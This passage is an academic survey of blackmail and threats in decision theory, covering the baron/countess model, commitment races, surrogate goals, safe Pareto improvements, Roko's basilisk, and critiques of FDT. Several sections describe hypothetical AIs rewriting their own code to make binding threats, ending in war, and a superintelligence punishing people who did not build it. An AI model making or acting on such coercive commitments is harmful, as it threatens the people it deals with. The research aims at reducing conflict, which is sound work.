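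If the countess is certain to pay, it makes no difference how much carrying out the threat would hurt the baron. Armstrong has him add that he will burn his palace and boil himself in tar, and he never has to do it because she pays. If she might refuse, then by the calculation given earlier for a blackmailer who would suffer from a refusal, he should be more than 91% sure of payment before he risks losing 100, and more than 99.99% sure before he risks losing 100,000.

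Armstrong also sketches the baron and the countess as programs. The baron's program checks that the countess would treat his tactic as fixed, then tests each tactic on a model of her. Her program works out which tactic he has, treats it as fixed, and compares paying with refusing. Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The predictor in Newcomb's problem has it over the agent, who takes the predictor's rule as given and chooses between one box and two. The countess's brother, an archduke, could have it over the baron. If he lets it be known that he will shoot the baron for blackmailing her or for telling, the baron keeps quiet for the same reason that she would have paid.

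Two people can't hold this position over each other, and the model gives it to the baron. The countess can pay or refuse, but she has no tactic of refusing whichever tactic he adopts. Armstrong admits that the argument is simplified and that his two programs might run forever against other opponents. Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* asked why the countess couldn't already have committed never to pay. One answered that whoever commits first wins, provided the other side learns of it in time. Another thought that "first" meant nothing here, because an agent's source code already determines how she would respond, no matter when she works it out. This is close to the updateless view, under which the countess never needs a separate step to bind herself, and the same argument applies to the baron's source code.

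### When both sides choose policies

Suppose the baron and the countess can each either commit or adapt. The baron can commit to making the threat and carrying it out whatever she would do, and the countess can commit to refusing whatever he would do. A player who adapts finds out what the other has done and chooses the best response. If neither commits, suppose they haggle and she pays him 5.

| | The countess adapts | The countess commits to refusing |
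|---|---|---|
| The baron adapts | Baron 5, countess −5 | Baron 0, countess 0 |
| The baron commits to threatening | Baron 10, countess −10 | Baron −100, countess −100 |

The baron and the countess each do best to commit if the other will adapt, and to adapt if the other has committed. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the baron threatens and the countess pays, and in the other, he leaves her alone because she would refuse.

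For ordinary players, the order of moves would often determine which of the two to expect, because Selten's subgame perfection rules out plans that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came. That test doesn't help if both players are updateless, because each carries out whatever policy looked best beforehand, including the parts that hurt the player itself, so it is as if they had chosen their policies simultaneously.

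Under UDT, the countess and the baron must each rely on prior beliefs about how the other's policy depends on their own. If the countess believes that the baron will predict her policy and adapt to it, committing is worth 0 to her and adapting is worth −10, so she commits. If the baron believes the same about her, committing is worth 10 to him and adapting is worth 0, so he also commits, and they both lose 100. In FDT's terms, each has drawn a graph with an arrow from their own output to the other's choice. At least one of these graphs is wrong, and FDT provides no way to determine which.

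Nothing changes in principle if they are unsure of each other. Let *p* be the baron's probability that the countess will commit, and suppose he thinks his choice has no bearing on hers. Committing is then worth 10 − 110*p* to him and adapting is worth 5 − 5*p*, so he should commit if *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. The countess should commit if her probability that he will commit is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. Suppose each gives the other a 4% chance of committing. The baron expects 5.6 from committing and 4.8 from adapting, while the countess expects −4 and −5.2. Both therefore commit and lose 100, though neither has miscalculated. If both had started with 10%, they would have haggled. If only the baron had started with 10%, the countess would have kept her money.

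A resolution to refuse every threat is rather like a threat itself, since it amounts to telling the baron not to start or they will both suffer. If a theory endorses the countess's resolution because it makes other people adapt, it seems to endorse the baron's for the same reason. Yudkowsky's symmetry argument for twins in the prisoner's dilemma would not settle the matter here, because it would have both of them keep their resolutions and both would suffer.

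However, the two positions differ. If the countess gets her way, the baron is where he would have been had they never met, whereas if he gets his way, she is worse off than that. This comparison is the harm test from the discussion of threats and offers. Most people would think it favours the countess, but UDT's formula does not include it.

A reader of Armstrong's post proposed that the countess should pay only people who would have threatened her even if they were certain she would refuse, and not people who made themselves that way, or whom somebody else made that way, in order to collect. She would then refuse a baron who committed himself for the money but pay a man who had always been spiteful. The rule requires her to know how the blackmailer became that way, and if she mistakes a spiteful man for a calculating one, she loses 100.

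### The commitment race

If the side that adapts loses, each side has a reason to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can end badly for everyone when the agents are consequentialists, meaning that they choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In a game of Chicken between two of them, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

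Whether an agent commits first depends on what she has learned about the other agent when she decides, not on clock time, because she will adapt to any commitment she already knows about. An agent who becomes updateless is in effect making a great many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo expects consequentialists to want to become updateless as early as they can, when they know least about whom they will meet.

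In his example, two artificial intelligences think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war.

These two standards can clash when, for example, two parties are dividing $100 and one of them can use at most $60. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, so the party with the limit gets $37.50 and the other gets $62.50. If each party is committed to the standard that favours it, they demand $112.50 in total. Both standards are respectable, and neither party thinks it is making a threat.

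Kokotajlo argues that even a clever agent that sees this coming may commit carelessly, because the pressure to commit early works against being careful. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing while the others are still learning. In response to the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, he says that an artificial agent could bind itself by altering its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might have less of a reputation to lose. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

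A more optimistic post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence), proposed that an agent can escape its opponent's influence by committing before it simulates the opponent. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. The more modest claim that remains is that if both sides race to commit and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal keeps the overlap from leading to disaster.

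### The price of not updating

The race makes it risky for the countess to learn about the baron. If he can foresee that she will find out whether he has committed and then respond accordingly, he will commit. Even thinking hard about what he is likely to do could hurt her in the same way, if she would adapt to her conclusion. So she is tempted to commit at once, based on whatever vague opinions she already has. An updateless agent ignores the result of one coin toss in counterfactual mugging, but in a commitment race it may end up ignoring most of what it could have learned about its opponent.

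Defenders of updatelessness object that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because she can respond to it in whatever way her prior recommends, including by carrying on as before. That is correct, but she still has to decide which of her later acts may depend on which facts. If she lets her response depend on whether the baron is truly stubborn, she avoids some collisions but gives him a reason to become stubborn, or to appear so. The right balance depends on what sort of people she expects to meet, which she has to judge from her prior. Two updateless agents with different priors can therefore choose incompatible policies.

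An agent could compromise by updating on the results of her own calculations but not on her observations. She would then never have a reason to stop thinking. But if Omega based a counterfactual mugging on a remote digit of pi instead of a coin, she would refuse to pay once she had worked out the digit. She could also lose to opponents who commit before they calculate. More intelligence may not help her much, because her opponents may be more intelligent too, just as getting better at chess makes it easier to beat a given human but not a copy of oneself.

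### Changing one's mind without giving in

An early commitment can be bad because the agent gave some possibility the wrong probability or never thought of it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) deals with the second kind of mistake. In its version of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor who moves first but knows what she would do. She gets 0 if he swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to drive on even when she sees him driving on, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, so she gets 0.

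Suppose he might be "crazy", meaning that he drives on regardless of her policy. If the probability of this is *p*, her expected payoff is −10*p* if her policy is to drive on and −1 if it is to swerve when he drives on. She should swerve if *p* is more than one tenth. The calculation is the same for a victim who may be facing an indiscriminate blackmailer, with the demand in place of the loss from swerving and the threatened damage in place of the crash.

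But Alice may never have thought of the crazy type. She commits to driving on, expecting the predictor to swerve, and then sees him coming straight at her. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to the crazy type at the outset, had she thought of it, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If her answer is 20%, driving on would have been worth −2, so she swerves. His driving on only brings the possibility that he is crazy to her attention. She doesn't count it as evidence for that possibility, so she remains updateless about everything she had already thought of.

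A normal predictor can take advantage of this. He knows that if he drives on, Alice will consider that he might be crazy and swerve, so he drives on and she gets −1 instead of 0. A blackmailer could do much the same by giving his victim reason to wonder whether he is mad. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her revised prior. They define a variant for people who care more about avoiding exploitation. In this game, the variant has Alice drive on, so she crashes if the other driver really is crazy. They prefer the exploitable version. They leave open how an agent should set her revised priors, and when she would want to permanently stop considering new possibilities.

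### Commitments that depend on the other side's

An agent could also make a conditional commitment. If two programs can read each other's code, each can commit to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other is committed to doing the same. Then neither has to go first, and neither can be cheated. This works only if each can check what the other would do and they agree on what counts as cooperating.

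Bargaining makes the second requirement hard to meet. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something they both want. Both may do so, because neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Each may also decide to keep its commitment unconditional. If it promised to drop its demand on finding that the other had made an incompatible one, an opponent who knew of the promise would make a high demand to force it to give way.

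### Making a collision cheaper

Some proposals try to reduce the damage when neither side yields, without changing the contest itself. Caspar Oesterheld suggested one in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. According to the group's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

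*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) gives the standard example. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore changes her goals so that she also cares very strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal hardly affects her life. Bob now threatens to make one instead. She may still pay him, as she would have before, but if the bargaining fails, Bob makes the sphere instead of killing her.

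Bob has to believe that Alice really has changed, but once she has, she would rather he didn't know, since the knowledge invites threats. Threatening to make the sphere also has to be about as useful to him as the original threat. If making the sphere is easier than committing murder, Alice will receive more threats. If it is harder, Bob may go on threatening her life, or punish her for trying the trick. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that neither side is likely to know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

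Yudkowsky objected that the trick doesn't last, because an agent who now cares about spheres has the same reason to protect that new goal with another surrogate. Baumann thinks she could prevent this by also caring about keeping her new goals. He also points out that an updateless agent wouldn't have to change her goals. If the best policy by her original goals is to treat threats about spheres as seriously as threats to her life, she will follow it.

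In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea to safe Pareto improvements. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would have bargained without it, so they don't have to predict who would have won or agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni defines a safe Pareto improvement as a transformation *f* of the parties' programs such that, for every combination of programs **p** they might have used, each party does at least as well under *f*(**p**) as under **p**. For example, two countries might agree to bargain exactly as before but to settle a failed negotiation by simulating a war and honouring the result.

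A "renegotiation program" first makes its usual demand. If the other side refuses and is also running a renegotiation program, it proposes a less destructive outcome for the failed bargain, and accepts if the two proposals match. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) show that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party prefers to renegotiate and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely.

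The baron gets 0 if he gives in completely, and the countess gets −10 if she does. They could both get these payoffs if she burned the 10 instead of paying it to him. If both had committed, this would leave each far better off than at −100. But if they could rely on this arrangement, neither would lose anything by committing. A pair who would otherwise have haggled and ended with 5 and −5 might both commit and end with 0 and −10.

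The improvement is therefore reliable only if both sides make the demands they would have made without it. DiGiovanni calls one form of this condition participation independence, which requires each side to make the same demands as if the other had declined to take part. He lists several open questions, including whether the results hold when one side can commit before the other, and whether the parties can verify how a program would have behaved against a different opponent. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would create a new bargaining problem. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so even agents trying to reduce the harm from conflict have a reason to commit early.

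*Summer Update 2026* reports that the Center on Long-Term Risk published DiGiovanni's agenda in April 2026, after a workshop in February. Part of the work is to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements later, and DiGiovanni has since published a guide to these tests, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026). These remedies make mistakes by the countess and the baron less disastrous, but they don't settle whether she should pay.

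### A threat from someone who does not exist yet

The most notorious application of these ideas is Roko's basilisk, which involves a threat that nobody has made. In a 2010 LessWrong post, a contributor called Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI that wants to help humanity. People die every day whom it could have saved, so it would have wanted people to build it sooner. It might therefore have a policy of punishing anyone who had foreseen it and not done all they could to bring it about. People who worked this out in advance would be frightened into helping. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject on the site for several years, which made it much better known. The basilisk is a mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it.

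An AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to adopt the policy, because nothing it did could affect what people had done before it existed. TDT seemed to remove this obstacle. If people in 2010 could predict whether the AI would punish them, its choice to punish would also determine what they had predicted, much as taking one box determines what Newcomb's predictor foresaw. Like the baron, the AI has a tactic that its victims treat as fixed.

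A person who would not give in can answer as the countess does. If she would do the same whatever the AI's policy was, punishing her uses up resources and gains the AI nothing. The AI can check the record of what she did, so it doesn't have to guess. She can't be sure that it won't punish people regardless of whether the threat ever influenced them, but then it would not be punishing them for the reason Roko gave.

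The argument also requires the victim to predict the blackmailer, since she receives no letter as she would in ordinary blackmail. Let *d* be the amount by which a person's chance of helping is higher if the AI would really punish her than if it wouldn't, and let *B* be what her help is worth to the AI. A policy of punishing is worth having only if *d* × *B* is greater than what the AI expects to lose by carrying it out. A person in 2010 could not examine the AI's code or reproduce its reasoning. Roko's post might have frightened her, but it would have frightened her just as much if the AI was never going to punish anyone. In that case *d* is close to zero and, in TDT's terms, no arrow runs from the AI's output to her belief.

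She could just as easily imagine a different AI that punishes people for having helped Roko's AI, and she has no better way of predicting which of the two will exist. The second AI would be to Roko's AI what No-mega is to Omega in counterfactual mugging.

Finally, once the AI exists, it already has what the threat was meant to obtain. Punishing people would only use up resources and harm some of the people it wants to help. An updateless AI would punish them anyway if the policy had been worth adopting, just as an updateless agent pays Omega. But that agent pays because Omega's prediction depended on whether she would pay. If people's behaviour never depended on what the AI would do, the AI has no more reason to punish them under UDT than under causal decision theory.

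## Is it rational to refuse when the threat has already been made?

The argument for refusing to pay is that it makes threats less likely. But once a letter has come, the blackmailer has already started the program, and nothing the victim does can change that. If she refuses, she knowingly loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Critics of FDT think refusing can't be rational at that point, however useful it was to be someone who would refuse.

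The objection applies only if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer mistakenly threatens nine in every 10,000 people who would refuse, and the question is what one of those nine should do.

### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering blackmail. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her, people will learn both that she is a blackmailer and what he did, which is bad for both of them. He would do better to pay, and because Stormy knows this, she has good reason to blackmail him. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her, she would leave him alone. Schwarz accepts this. On the standard view, it shows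 that being irrational is sometimes an advantage, whereas under FDT exposing her is the rational choice.

Schwarz then supposes that a blackmailer wants just $1, once, to keep a secret that would ruin you. She is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but he replies that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

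With a demand this small, FDT would usually recommend paying too. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. The two theories disagree only when the blackmailer is at least that accurate, and then only about what the very few people she misjudges should do.

A reader of Schwarz's post objected that his cases were impossible, since an FDT agent would never have received the letter. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. The reader also argued that FDT agents still do better with a fallible predictor, because its mistakes are rare. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he would rather compare how well each theory's followers do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those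 problems came about. Having the letter in hand is one of those problems, and CDT does better in it. He can't prove that his test is the right one either.

A defender of FDT can also deny that a better rule would have spared the nine. Suppose the rule was to refuse except when the blackmailer has made a mistake. Any letter to a refuser is a mistake, so someone who followed this rule would pay whenever a letter came, and the blackmailer would have predicted that they would pay.

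This explains why the rule can't have the exception, but it doesn't give any of the nine a reason to follow the rule, because the blackmailer has already made the wrong prediction.

The exception becomes possible if something besides the letter reveals the mistake. Suppose the blackmailer predicts only how people would respond to the letter alone, and a reliable witness tells every misjudged refuser about the error soon after the letter arrives. An FDT agent who compares whole policies would then refuse if she had only the letter but pay once she had heard from the witness. Her average cost would fall from $900 to 90 cents. But a blackmailer who knew about the witness could deliberately threaten refusers and wait for the witness to change their minds.

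### Procreation and pride

Schwarz also objects to how FDT calculates the value of refusing. Nearly all of that value comes from days on which no letter arrives and nobody refuses anything. He concludes that the calculation measures what would happen if FDT recommended refusing, rather than what would happen if the agent refused. Such a recommendation would affect everyone who follows FDT.

His case Procreation depends on that difference. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, there is a significant chance he would never have been born. So under FDT he should have a child, although he already exists. A CDT follower with the same father would have no child and a much better life.

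A person who refuses blackmail at least owes her safety to her own way of deciding, whereas the son in Procreation owes his existence to how his father decided and would exist whether or not he himself followed FDT. A reader replied that the story leads to an infinite regress, since the father would have needed an FDT father of his own, and so on. But Schwarz's case requires only that the son think his father was probably in the same position. A defender of FDT could still question whether father and son really face the same problem, since they have different evidence.

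Schwarz proposes another way to build an agent who is hard to blackmail, by changing what she wants. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than give in, refusing is rational under CDT. Stormy can foresee this as easily as she could foresee that he follows FDT. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have protected people in this way, and that a CDT agent who cares about others would do well in a world like ours.

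In mechanical blackmail, the victim's pride would justify refusing only if it were worth more than $999,000 to her. Refusing would then be consistent with her own aims, since avoiding humiliation is one of them. But her pride would also make her refuse a blackmailer who threatens everyone, whom FDT recommends paying, unless she felt humiliated only by people who had chosen her because they expected her to pay.

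### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, turns the objection into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If a person is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. With no uncertainty, she doesn't need to calculate expected utilities. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle, and he designed a case called Bomb to show that FDT doesn't.

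An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note saying that it predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, but she is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

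CDT and EDT both recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left. An agent whose policy is to take Right almost always pays $100, while one whose policy is to take Left almost always finds it empty and pays nothing. Even if the agent valued her life at $1 trillion, the risk of dying would cost her only a trillionth of a dollar on average. Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse for her than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

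But the agent can see the bomb. If she takes Left, she is the one person in a trillion trillion whom the predictor misjudged, and she dies to save $100. The Bomb case has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, with the $100 as the demand, death as the damage and taking Left as refusing to pay.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* replies that critics overlook subjunctive dependence, in which the agent's choice and the predictor's prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* also answers MacAskill's charge that FDT makes bizarre recommendations. But MacAskill's case already includes this dependence, because the predictor simulates the agent. He can agree that people who would take the Left box nearly always find it empty, and still deny that this should matter to someone who is looking at a bomb.

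Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories, gives a more direct reply in a comment under MacAskill's essay. In his view, a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it, and we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. The failure rate in Bomb implies that things could have gone otherwise, so he thinks we may count the other outcomes. Taking Left is best according to the probabilities that define the problem.

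MacAskill finds this standard unappealing. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. He thinks that maximising expected utility by your old beliefs would mean choosing avocado. Demski correctly answers that the best policy by your old beliefs is to eat whichever you turn out to like, which shows that UDT's followers can learn. But no one has predicted which sandwich you will choose, so the best policy and the best act are the same. In Bomb they differ, and Demski's answer doesn't explain why the agent should prefer the policy once she knows that the predictor has failed.

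Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids a rescued hitchhiker to pay the driver once he is home, since he then knows that paying will only cost him money. Anyone who thinks he should pay has to reject the principle or restrict it. A restricted version might let him pay because he is better off than if he had never intended to. That exception wouldn't cover a blackmail victim whose blackmailer wrongly expected him to give in, because he is no better off for having intended to refuse.

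### The same letter, different advice

FDT's advice to the victim, like TDT's, depends on how the blackmailer made her prediction. MacAskill points out that if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by knowing only where people come from. Such a predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Two blackmail victims could therefore receive identical letters from equally accurate blackmailers and get opposite advice from FDT.

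MacAskill thinks this leads to arbitrary jumps in FDT's advice. Suppose that a lesion like the one in the smoking case makes people take one box and also causes money to be in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that someone examines people for the lesion and puts the money in herself if she finds it. If she counts as a predictor, FDT recommends taking one box. There are many cases in between, in which the examiner understands more or less of what she is doing, and somewhere among them a tiny change would reverse the advice. He also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs, since that depends on how we interpret its outputs.

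Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT's defenders could accept taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor relies on a mere correlation, which is consistent with how FDT handles the smoking lesion. MacAskill replies that this gives up much of FDT's original appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Limiting FDT's advice in this way seems more natural for blackmail, since refusing protects nobody from a blackmailer who chooses her victims only by where they were born.

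### Could the victim be the prediction?

Another reply, from a LessWrong user called dxu, is that the victim may be wrong to think she is real. To predict what the victim will do, the blackmailer has to consider a hypothetical victim who receives a letter, and the story could be about that one. According to dxu, a victim who pays is almost certainly real, and one who refuses is very probably hypothetical. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

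The reply is stronger if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of each victim reading the letter. Suppose she simulates everyone once and then wrongly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse. Among refusers, there are 10,000 simulated readings of the letter for every nine real ones. If a refuser can't tell whether her reading is simulated or real, and treats every reading as equally likely to be hers, she should be more than 99.9% sure that she is in a simulation. If she is, her refusal would protect the real person from the threat.

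This persuades her only if she cares about the real person. One commenter under MacAskill's essay imagined a selfish agent in Bomb who reasons that if she is a simulation, she will vanish whatever she chooses, and if she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she takes Right. The commenter observed that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole world histories and nothing in a history marks one person as "me". A second commenter replied that before opening her eyes, even the selfish agent would have committed to taking Left. The first agreed, but didn't know how to answer an agent who says she never made that commitment.

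The same commenter pointed out that MacAskill does not say what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, an updateless agent can plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when there is a bomb. The predictor will then almost always leave Left empty, and if the predictor makes a mistake, the agent pays $100 and lives. In this case UDT recommends taking Right when there is a bomb, as MacAskill does. The two disagree only if the simulation also sees a bomb. That version corresponds to a blackmailer who predicts how her victim would respond to a letter.

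*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 critique, rejects the whole line of thought. Its author knows that he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation is not. But if this knowledge could affect his choice, a simulation without it might choose differently and so predict him poorly.

This reply fails when the blackmailer forms a rough opinion of the victim without simulating anyone, as many do. It also fails if the victim has evidence that she is real that no simulation would include, such as the witness who reports the blackmailer's mistake. She then knows that the letter is real and that she is the one who has to deal with it.

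### A useful disposition can lead to a foolish act

Philosophers were arguing about this long before FDT. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention two very similar earlier proposals, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. Gauthier held that an act can be rational because it comes from a disposition (a settled tendency to act in a certain way) that is good for the agent to have, even if the act is bad for her.

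Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against this with a story about two men on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his intentions. One always carries out his threats and hopes to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second man can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he succeeds. Then the first man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

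The second man had good reason to become someone who ignores threats. Parfit denies that this makes it rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational if the man had reasonably expected the disposition to make his life go better. He later added that the man must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better, which seems to let the man hand over the coconut.

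Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition once saved the man's life. Acquiring it therefore did make his life go better, and under Gauthier's revised view he should act on it now, even though he will die. A rescue party has also just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Parfit thinks that Gauthier would have to revise his view again and say that an act is rational if the disposition behind it is good for the agent at the time of acting. But then people could rationally break a promise as soon as being trustworthy stopped benefiting them, and Gauthier wanted to show that keeping such promises is rational.

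The three versions differ on what one of the nine misjudged victims should do. Under the first, she should refuse because she reasonably expected to gain by being a refuser. Under the second, she should refuse only if being a refuser has already saved her more than $999,000, which would take a thousand earlier demands of $1,000. Under the third, she should pay. FDT, like the first version, recommends refusing, but it does so by comparing the results of refusing and paying in all the situations where someone might have predicted her choice.

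Another of Parfit's examples, which he takes from Schelling, is a problem for Gauthier but not for FDT. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view seems to imply that this is rational, since it comes from a disposition that is protecting his children. FDT doesn't imply this, because the drug deters the robber whether or not the man burns the manuscripts, so burning them achieves nothing useful.

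Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to Gauthier's early argument for his view. Gauthier began with the standard theory of self-interest, argued that it would be in our interest to believe his own theory instead, and concluded that his was true. But the two theories contradict each other, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, its implications about what we should believe don't matter. The same objection applies to anyone who argues that FDT must be correct because CDT agents would want to stop following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that a correct theory of rational choice must recommend its own use, which Parfit would deny.

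### Returning help and resisting threats

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) offers a subtler theory that starts from promises. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week after that. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour, so he will gain nothing by returning her help. She will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return. Gauthier argues that he can't give this assurance if he expects to have sufficient reason to break it. So if the farmer judges each act by what he will gain from then on, he harvests alone.

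Gauthier concludes that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. The best one he can choose is to give a sincere assurance and keep it, which gives him a reason to help his neighbour even after his own crops are in.

Gauthier judges threats differently from the farmer's intention to return help and the hitchhiker's intention to pay. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier holds that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it, and therefore never rational to form an intention to do such a thing. The farmer passes this test because he is better off returning the help than he would have been harvesting alone. The hitchhiker passes because he would have died in the desert without his intention to pay.

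A victim who intends to refuse, but whom the blackmailer misjudges and threatens anyway, seems to fail Gauthier's test. She loses $1,000,000 by acting on her intention, but would have paid only $1,000 if she had never formed it. The test therefore supports paying the driver but not refusing the blackmailer, although FDT treats the two cases alike. Soares and Fallenstein trace policy selection to Gauthier's 1994 work, but UDT goes further than he did.

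The restriction also leaves the victim exposed, because if it is irrational for her even to intend to refuse, a blackmailer who understands this can safely threaten her. Gauthier admits that because people deliberate at different times, no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always make a person's life go as well as possible.

### Binding oneself and deciding

Edward McClennen defended a related idea, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out because she adopted it, even when she would choose differently if she considered the last step by itself. A resolute victim who planned to refuse blackmail would still refuse when the letter came.

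Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that the ability to bind oneself would be useful, but denies that binding amounts to choosing. He uses "binding" to mean turning one's later self into an automaton that is sure to carry out the plan. An agent who had bound herself before the prediction in Newcomb's problem would take one box without deciding anything. Likewise, a blackmail victim who had bound herself would refuse, but her refusal would not show that refusing is the right decision for someone still free to pay.

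Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne use binding to defend standard decision theory. They argue that it shouldn't count against a rule if it leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. Carl could use this defence in mechanical blackmail, because he would have lost nothing if he had signed a contract in time. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham argues that the claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. He also considers a theory under which agents act as they would have bound themselves to act. Schwarz groups this theory with Fisher's and with FDT.

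The defence works less well in Retro Blackmail, where the agent declines a patch that would bind it to refuse. A causal theorist would have to say that the patch was offered too late, since the blackmailer was already using the original code.

Schwarz doubts that it is always wise to bind oneself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude the case of a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because they consider it unfair. Schwarz calls a similar case Newcomb's Revenge. He doesn't see why it is less fair than Newcomb's problem, and thinks we can't say which of the two we are more likely to face. Someone could also reward people who would pay blackmailers. A reader replied that many people in ordinary life judge our character to decide how far to trust us, whereas hardly anyone rewards us for being untrustworthy. That seems right about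 trust, but whether it extends to blackmail depends on how many blackmailers choose their victims by judging whether they would pay.

### Is FDT a theory of commitment?

Some defenders of FDT propose a compromise: CDT may be right about which act is rational, while FDT describes how a person should act if she wants to stay loyal to her past self. Everyone agrees that, before any threat, it would be good to commit to refusing. So she could make one general commitment, as early as possible, to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She would then refuse the blackmailer out of something like loyalty, without having to claim that refusing changes the past or brings her more money.

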